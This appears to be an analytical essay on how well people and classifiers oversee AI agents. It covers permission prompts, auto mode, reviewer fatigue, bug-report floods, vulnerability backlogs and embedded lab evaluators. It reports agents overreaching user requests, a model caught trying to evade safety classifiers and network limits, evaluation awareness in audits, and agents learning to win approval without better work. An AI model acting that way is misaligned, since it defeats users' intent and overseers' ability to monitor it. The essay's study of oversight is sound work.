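Adding the testers' reviews to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. The 5 percent figure is imprecise because it is based on only six catches, but it suggests that people reviewing this way would add little as a backup.

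The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. The fall looks like a vigilance decrement, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If long sessions came mostly from testers who approved everything quickly, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than time spent working.

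Other features of the study may have lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe to break. A developer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But that developer may be in more of a hurry, and the command in the study was easier to catch because it was clearly dangerous.

Each tester saw only one such command, so the 13.6 percent could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. In the first case, an organisation could look for the careful reviewers and give them the important work. In the second, it would have to change the conditions for everyone.

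Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers. Someone who refused 13.6 percent of all prompts at random would get the same catch rate. The testers probably weren't refusing at random, since Claude Code's users refuse only 3 percent of ordinary prompts, but the published figures don't rule it out.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in an article explaining why the classifier it had built to block dangerous commands should replace manual approval by default. An independent team might choose commands that are harder for the classifier or easier for people, but its results would have to be very different to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

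### Eighteen requests in plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error in people without a professional software background. In one group, 34 people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People blocked 59.6 percent of these, and they also blocked 5.9 percent of the actions the task required, which is their false alarm rate. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

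They had easier conditions than Anthropic's testers. Nearly two in five actions were bad, the whole day had only 18 prompts, and each prompt described the action in ordinary words. Yan did not vary these conditions separately, so we can't tell which helped. Some of the misses are debatable. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

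Asking people fewer questions did not obviously help. For another 44 people, a model let eight required actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked those seven 53.9 percent of the time. But fatigue was probably not the main problem, because both groups saw so few prompts.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow a category, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules still required their attention each time. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group.

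### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts is auto mode, in which the classifier makes most of these decisions. File reads and edits inside the project don't need the classifier's approval. It judges riskier actions, such as shell commands, in two stages. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking. If that check flags the action, a slower second check reasons about it and makes the final decision.

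The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue that an action is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. The analysts in the Greenfields trial had no such protection against a persuasive agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

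In March, Anthropic reported results on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first check alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5 percent, and adding the second lowered it to 0.4 percent. But the second check also raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

With a sample of only 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

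At these rates, auto mode would stop 83 of the 100 bad actions among the first section's 10,000 daily actions, along with about 40 acceptable ones. People who performed like Yan's first group would stop 60 bad actions and 584 acceptable ones. People who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop 14 bad actions. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different tasks. The first section's careful reviewer would stop 80 bad actions, about as many as auto mode, but would need 333 hours a day.

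Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

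On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions generally in current versions. Users can still switch back to manual approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for commonly making users choose between answering prompts repeatedly and relying on an automated reviewer over which they may have little or no control. Auto mode partly addresses this criticism because users can add their own rules about what to trust and what to block, but a model still interprets those rules.

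Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice makes sense because such changes are few enough to read properly. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents said they watch an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. But a developer who has left approvals to a classifier for months will be out of practice when a high-stakes change comes up.

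### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry mainly about this loss of practice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing an automated system wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. The better the system works, the less its overseer does and the less prepared they are to step in. For example, when auto mode falls back to manual approval after 20 blocked actions, the user has to take over a session that has gone unusually badly and that they may not have been following.

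Mitchell and colleagues propose designing the agent and the surrounding work around the overseer's needs. They suggest familiar remedies such as breaks, rotation and having reviewers record their own view first. They also suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that people can judge related actions as a whole. Employers could also have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

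They also want to separate the overseer from the person who benefits when the agent's work is approved. With a coding agent, these are usually the same person, a developer who wants the task finished. A separate reviewer doesn't have that conflict of interest but has to learn what the task was, so each decision takes longer. A developer working alone can't separate the roles.

Mitchell and colleagues, like the Australian government report, suggest planting known errors. Anthropic's tester study did this once per person, but an employer would need many more tests to judge an individual. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 50 contains a planted error. If she catches five of the ten planted in a working week, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. A team of 20 would produce a useful average within a week, but not a fair score for any one member.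 Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They argue convincingly that this makes the user's job harder. The evidence that their remedies would solve the problem is weaker, because it comes mostly from separate studies of other kinds of work. Nobody has yet shown that the remedies combined would raise a developer's catch rate from 14 percent to anything near the classifier's 89 percent.

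Mitchell and colleagues' stronger argument concerns how the approvals are used later. If a developer trains its agents on them, approvals given out of fatigue count as positive feedback, and the agents may learn to win approval without doing better work, as the models did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Salerno and colleagues give a related warning about tools that use past approvals to decide when to stop asking. A user who has approved the same kind of command 30 times may trust it or may just want to finish work.

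The two responses differ most over how much time people should spend on oversight. Anthropic's reduces that time, which the evidence favours for routine commands in a project the user can restore. Mitchell and colleagues would increase it, which is easier to justify when a mistake could take down a production system. An organisation could do both by using the classifier for routine commands and using the time saved to review the few important ones carefully. It would have to plan for that, because otherwise developers will probably use the time to run more agents.

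### Intervening instead of approving

Experienced users approve commands one by one less often than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before auto mode, found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

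Anthropic explains this as a shift from checking each step to watching for moments when the agent needs correcting. The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports this, since 69 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. But 40 percent said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring, and during those runs they can miss the moments when they need to intervene.

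The interruption rate is also a poor measure of safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns pass without intervening. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons are mostly ordinary management of the work, and the figures don't show how often users stopped something harmful. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

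Sometimes the agent itself stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This saves attention because the user doesn't have to watch for when a question arises. It works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and an overeager agent usually doesn't recognise this when it deletes the wrong files.

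Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its data on approvals support its advice against requiring approval for every action. Ensuring that people can monitor and intervene is harder. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns run for more than 45 minutes, so the user either watches for long periods or finds out afterwards what the agent did.

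Finding out about a harmful action afterwards is often good enough if the user can undo the damage. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models through its public API, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and one person could review them in 160 minutes at two minutes each. Claude classified the actions in the sample, and the irreversible share may be higher in production work. Somebody, or more likely another classifier, would also have to pick out the 80 before they ran.

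## When AI output exceeds what people can read

Anthropic's employees direct more agents than they can keep up with. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's staff records, calendars and AI usage data, and on 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1. These agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* explains that they were waiting for an instruction, a confirmation or a decision about what to do next.

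### Estimating the reading time

The researchers also estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote. They converted the output from tokens to words, at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for one person's agents over one week:

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
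|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Non-technical staff as a whole would spend about half the work week on the reading. An engineer's 424 hours of reading would cover roughly 6.4 million words. If one person can read carefully for 30 hours a week, each engineer would need 14 full-time readers.

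The estimate is too high in that it includes every draft the agent later replaced, and nobody needs to read all of them. But it also understates the time needed for checking, because people can read an email at 250 words a minute but can't check a contract or code that fast. If only a tenth of an engineer's agent output needs checking, and checking takes five times as long as reading, the total is still 212 hours a week.

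### What the other measures miss

The 80 percent figure is harder to interpret. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the six-to-one ratio excludes waits longer than 30 minutes. If the 80 percent figure includes them, an agent that finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 the next morning counts as waiting for 15 hours, even though nobody neglected it.

Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It matters even less for safety, since an agent does no harm while it waits for an answer. A manager who treats the waiting as waste could make oversight worse. If employees answered fast enough to cut waiting from 80 to 40 percent of session time, the agents would work three times as much in the same time, and an engineer's weekly reading would grow from 424 hours to about 1,270. The answers would probably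 also be less careful, as with permission prompts.

Waiting becomes a problem when an urgent request is stuck behind trivial ones. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children, because a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as one with a bleeding finger. Social media platforms rank their queues by likely harm, but an employee whose agents all sound equally urgent has to open every request to find the urgent one.

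Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work" and found that it grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. It includes planning runs with several agents, having one agent review another and building dashboards to monitor the agents. One person made an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that employees had about 8,500 sets of standing instructions for their agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier.

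*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that an automatic classifier identified meta-work from 2,000 one-line chat summaries. That sample is large enough to show that the share of meta-work really rose, provided the classifier can recognise it from one line. But the figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't show how many hours people spend managing agents. It also combines monitoring, which helps people oversee the agents, with work that only lets them run more agents.

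In the study, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This offers some reassurance about code that people may not have read closely, and comparing removal rates is a useful way to measure quality without having anyone reread the code. However, engineers only remove a bug after somebody notices it. If they look less closely at the agents' code, equal removal rates could hide more bugs in it.

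All of this evidence comes from one company, which sells the agents it studied, tripled in size within a year and has not released the raw data. One employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". A bank or a hospital may never reach six agent hours per employee hour. But any organisation whose agents produce more than its staff can read will have to decide which output to leave unread.

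### Bug reports to curl

Anthropic's employees can at least start fewer agents. Maintainers of open-source software have less control because strangers send them the work. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay bounties for reports of security flaws, and AI made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a flaw.

According to LWN, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and tried public shaming, which worked somewhat better but not well enough. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, bringing the year's total to 20, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. Its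 notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says the rewards gave people too strong an incentive to "find and make up" problems in bad faith.

A maintainer who gets twenty reports in a month has far fewer to judge than a moderator who makes 300 decisions a day, but can't dismiss a claim about a security flaw in 80 seconds. Someone who knows the code has to work out whether an attacker could really do what the report describes, and the reporter can invent another claim in less time than that takes.

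According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, though nobody could determine what share of all AI reports they made up. Ending the bounty gave careful researchers less reason to help, but it also reduced the number of bad reports without anyone having to read them.

The reports have since become more competent, but a well-argued report may take longer to reject than an obviously invented one. In November 2026, Stenberg said that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) breaks down the 34 that curl had published. Curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. So 24 percent of the 25 decided reports were valid. If each decision took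 two hours, curl spent 50 hours to confirm six flaws, or more than eight hours per flaw.

### Finding, confirming, reporting and fixing

Curl's 45 reports came out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its most capable models. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the totals and a ledger of individual findings. The figures for 2 November show how far the work had got at each step:

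| Step | Who does it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | AI models | 37,966 possible flaws |
| Confirming | Human reviewers | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 judged valid |
| Reporting | Anthropic | 193 in the ledger still to report |
| Fixing | Maintainers | 4,866 reported and not marked fixed, 217 marked fixed |

The first two rows come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The other rows are VulnCheck's count of the ledger, as reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's count excludes duplicates and findings that Anthropic withdrew.

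There are too few people to confirm the possible flaws that AI models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Between 26 August and 2 November, reviewers checked 1,368 possible flaws, about 20 a day, while the models added roughly 11,800 over about the same period. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new.

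The reviewers judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be valid, which suggests that most of the backlog is real. VulnCheck doubts the rate because it is unclear how Anthropic treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. The rate is also doubtful because the dashboard's count of valid findings rose by 1,433 in those ten weeks, more than the number of findings reviewed. Either some earlier findings were judged valid on a second review, or Anthropic changed how it counts.

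Curl's maintainers could not rely on even an accurate rate to predict their own results. Curl is old, and many people have already searched it for flaws, so it probably has fewer left than most software. If a scanner raises the same number of false alarms everywhere, a larger share of its reports will be wrong for a program with few flaws. Similarly, when harmful actions are rare, most of the actions a good reviewer stops are harmless. Curl's maintainers may also disagree with Anthropic's reviewers about which bugs count as security flaws.

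Reporting takes little human time, and only 193 findings were waiting to be reported. But faster reporting can leave maintainers to confirm the findings. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything in bulk. Its new OSS Scanner lets projects request scans and sort the findings themselves. According to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), the reports include proposed fixes. A good fix saves the maintainer from writing one, but the maintainer still has to check that it solves the problem and doesn't break anything else.

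Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes experts who think the real bottleneck is fixing bugs. The ledger seems to support them, since only 15 more findings were marked "fixed" between VulnCheck's reviews in September and November. VulnCheck calls the total of 217 fixed findings a staggering failure.

However, the ledger is a poor record of what maintainers have done. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck had found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products.

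A flaw can also remain unfixed after careful review. The maintainer may have decided that it is harmless, put it behind more serious work, or written a fix that will ship with the next release. Curl had assessed 25 reports and rejected 19, so those 19 needed no fix. Other maintainers may not have opened their reports. The ledger would have to record when somebody first assessed each report and what they decided to show whether maintainers lack time to read reports or time to act on them.

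### A proof that nobody has to read line by line

AI systems now also write mathematics faster than mathematicians can referee it, but here a computer can do much of the checking. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

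Lean can't check that the theorem is the one people wanted. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a well-known claim in topology, illustrates the difficulty. Two spaces match continuously if one can be stretched into the other without tearing, and smoothly if this can be done without creases. Under the conjecture, every smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Disproving it would require showing that an "exotic" sphere exists, one that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

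A small mistake in the formal statement could make such a disproof trivial. If somebody relabels the points of the ordinary sphere in a way that involves a crease, the relabelled sphere has a different notion of what counts as smooth, so the statement "the sphere has a second smooth structure" is true and easy to prove. But the relabelled sphere is not exotic, because undoing the relabelling matches it smoothly with the original. A disproof of the conjecture has to rule out every possible smooth match. Lean would accept a correct proof of either claim, so someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and its definitions and confirm that they express the stronger one.

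Checking a formal theorem's statement and definitions takes far less time than refereeing its proof. Suppose the proof has 100,000 lines, the statement and its new definitions have 200, and an expert can read 50 lines an hour. Reading the proof would take 2,000 hours, while reading the statement and new definitions would take four. Ten experts could each check them independently in 40 hours total. Standard definitions take even less work because they are in a shared library and many people have already used and examined them.

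Mathematicians will still want to know why the theorem is true, whether it matters and whose earlier work it builds on, but they can rely on the result without answering any of these questions first. With an expert-graded benchmark, by contrast, a specialist must judge every answer before anyone can use the score.

### What a machine can check in other work

Most agent output falls between a formal proof and an essay, in that a computer can check only part of it. A report of a security flaw may include a short program that makes the software crash, and a computer can confirm the crash in seconds. Whether the crash is a security flaw depends on how people use the software and what an attacker could reach, the kind of judgment curl's maintainers had to make. A computer can also confirm that a proposed fix stops the crash, but it can't decide whether the fix is a sensible change to the program.

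For ordinary code, a reviewer can similarly save time by reading a short test instead of a long program, as long as the test captures what the program is supposed to do. Unlike a Lean proof, a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. If the agent writes both the program and the test, it may leave the same case out of both.

Work that needs judgment soon takes up most of the reviewers' time. Suppose agents produce 200 pieces of work a day, and each takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 6,000 minutes, but five reviewers have only 1,800 usable minutes between them. If a machine can verify half of the work against a statement that takes three minutes to read, the total falls to 3,300 minutes. Better verification tools can't bring the total below 3,000, because the other 100 pieces still take 30 minutes each.

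How much human attention an organisation can save depends on what its agents do. Engineers can define many of their requirements precisely enough to test. A computer can check whether the quotations and cross-references in a contract are correct, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the contract protects the client.

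## How AI labs allocate expert review

Before an AI lab releases a new model, it has to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or work against its own developers. No program can check the answers to these questions the way Lean checks a proof, so labs need help from specialists, whose time can cost more than $100 an hour.

Labs describe expert review in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and reports how the lab tested it. A risk report, which Anthropic publishes on a separate schedule, assesses the dangers from all its models together. Both mostly report results, so readers have to infer where people took part.

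### Claude Opus 5, from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. It was a strong model but not the company's most capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, judge safety and adversarially test its models. It also saves copies of the model at different points in training, called snapshots, and usually tests several of them.

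For biological weapons, the card lists only automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences. Claude Mythos Preview had a more labor-intensive examination in April. Anthropic's card for that model includes red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities, and two uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. Anthropic may skip such trials for a model that isn't at the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment.

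Five automated tests measured how well Opus 5 could hack. The UK government's AI Security Institute also ran the model against simulated networks and tested its behaviour. Anthropic's staff used the model in a pilot and reported informally on how it behaved. Software monitored this internal use. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it checked, the software caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately.

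*Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of an earlier model's card, describes Anthropic's decision process. One team tested for specific capabilities, another criticised its findings, and the result went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the final decision. The officer and Amodei presumably have time to read little more than the teams' reports.

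Anthropic ran most of the tests on Opus 5 internally. The model's system card credits outside testers, but neither its note on external testing nor its account of the risk assessment process gives the number of people, hours or days involved.

The figures labs give for expert review measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and targeted red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity, but its introduction doesn't give the number of red-teamers or their hours. WaveSpeed reports that expert contractors checked 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time. A clinical psychiatrist also spent about 20 hours in sessions with the model, according to *Overview*, a summary of its card. Labs rarely report expert hours, and these were spent on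 the model's psychology rather than its ability to cause a catastrophe.

| Stage | Automated | Human sample | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests on snapshots | Crowd workers compare answers and attack the model | METR, on one OpenAI training run (planned) |
| Biology | All listed tests of Opus 5 | Uplift trials of Mythos Preview | Expert red-teaming of Mythos Preview |
| Hacking | Five tests of Opus 5 | 198 reports by Mythos Preview | UK AI Security Institute |
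| Behaviour | Audits run by AI, monitoring of internal use | Staff reports from the pilot | UK AI Security Institute |
| Release decision | – | – | Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive |
| After release | Classifiers that block misuse | Rewards for outsiders who find ways past the safeguards | METR's reviews of risk reports |

### How cheap tests decide what specialists examine

Anthropic's biology policy has two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

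Anthropic assumed that Opus 5 had crossed the lower threshold instead of trying to prove whether it had, because the model was more capable than earlier ones it had treated that way. It then applied the corresponding safeguards. This saves expert time, since the exact answer matters less once the safeguards are in place. One drawback is that the classifiers block some questions from legitimate biologists.

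Anthropic had to use judgment to decide whether Opus 5 crossed the higher threshold. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology, and it had already judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, so it concluded that Opus 5 didn't either.

The conclusion is sensible if the verdict on Mythos 5 was right, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 called that verdict much less clear than the verdicts on previous models. Any mistake in the Mythos 5 verdict would carry over to Opus 5.

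The result of such a comparison also depends on which model the lab uses as the reference. Suppose a lab calls in specialists whenever a model scores at least 10 percent higher than the reference, and each new model scores 4 percent higher than the one before. If the reference is the last model the specialists examined, the lab calls them in again for the third new model. If the reference is the previous release, the lab never calls them in again, even though the fifth new model scores 22 percent higher than the last one they examined. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its strongest model, which avoids the worst of this problem.

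Tests that need little expert time also become less useful as models improve. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.6 had already saturated Anthropic's cyber risk tests, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish it from a stronger model. The lab then has to build harder tests or send more questions to people.

### AI systems that read the transcripts

To study a model's behaviour, labs collect huge numbers of transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. Checking a few at random would usually miss rare misconduct, so an AI system reads the transcripts first and picks out the suspicious ones.

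cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined each audit transcript with tools that reveal some of what the model represents internally. A judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 on several questions, including whether the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this suspicion had affected something the model did.

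By this measure, 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema finds the card confusingly worded and objects that it barely estimates how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A person could study every flagged transcript and still not know what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

The AI reader may also share blind spots with the model it reviews. If both come from the same lab and learned from similar data, an excuse from one may persuade the other. For example, OpenAI's automated grader for office work did worse on the output of capable OpenAI models. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Such a review isn't independent, though it may catch errors that people overlook.

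Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 bad ones, and an AI reader flags 1,000 transcripts, including 80 of the bad ones. Even if people read all 1,000 and judge each one correctly, they will miss the 20 bad transcripts among the 999,000 that nobody opened.

An audit sample of another 1,000 unflagged transcripts would have only a 2 percent chance of including any of the 20 bad ones the first AI reader missed. To have a 95 percent chance, people would have to read about 150,000, which would take 5,000 hours at two minutes each. Adding a second AI reader would take much less human time. If it also missed a fifth of the bad transcripts, it would reduce the number missed from 20 to four if its mistakes were unrelated to the first reader's, but would catch none of the 20 if it had the same blind spots.

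A lab could check this by planting many kinds of bad transcripts and counting how many each reader misses. It could also let outsiders search the unflagged records with their own methods, as OpenAI has agreed to let METR do.

### Outside reviewers before 2026

Outside testing used to start late and leave testers little time. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested o3 before release and had received early versions as well as the final candidates. But METR said it had less time to test o3 than earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

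Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model may also be too late. Staff can use a model inside the company long before its release, and it may do harm there. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues that final tests could not have caught the behaviour behind that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

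Early access would help reviewers see the right evidence, and more time would help them understand it. A reviewer with three months and only the finished model might test it thoroughly but learn little about how the company used it, while one who gets a training snapshot on Monday and has to answer by Friday may not understand what it shows.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in October 2026. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic also works with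 the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later under broader redaction terms, shows how much these rights matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

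Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. But redaction also makes expert review scarcer. The few people with access have to do all the checking, and everyone else has to trust them, whereas any qualified reader could recheck public evidence without using the lab's resources.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though labs give it model access and computing credits.

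METR has criticised Anthropic, however. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research and found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. The review is evidence that METR is honest, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, since METR could publish its objections but couldn't delay a release.

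### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the assessors' own announcements give the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | People and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
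| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and a separate test of its monitors | – | – |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | Findings as the work progresses |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run and sample transcripts from it, including ones that OpenAI's monitors may not have flagged. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

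Conditions on what assessors can publish use up some of their time. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team may publicly explain what limited its work, but it can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An assessor might learn where to look from a passing remark at lunch, but turning that remark into a published finding could take days.

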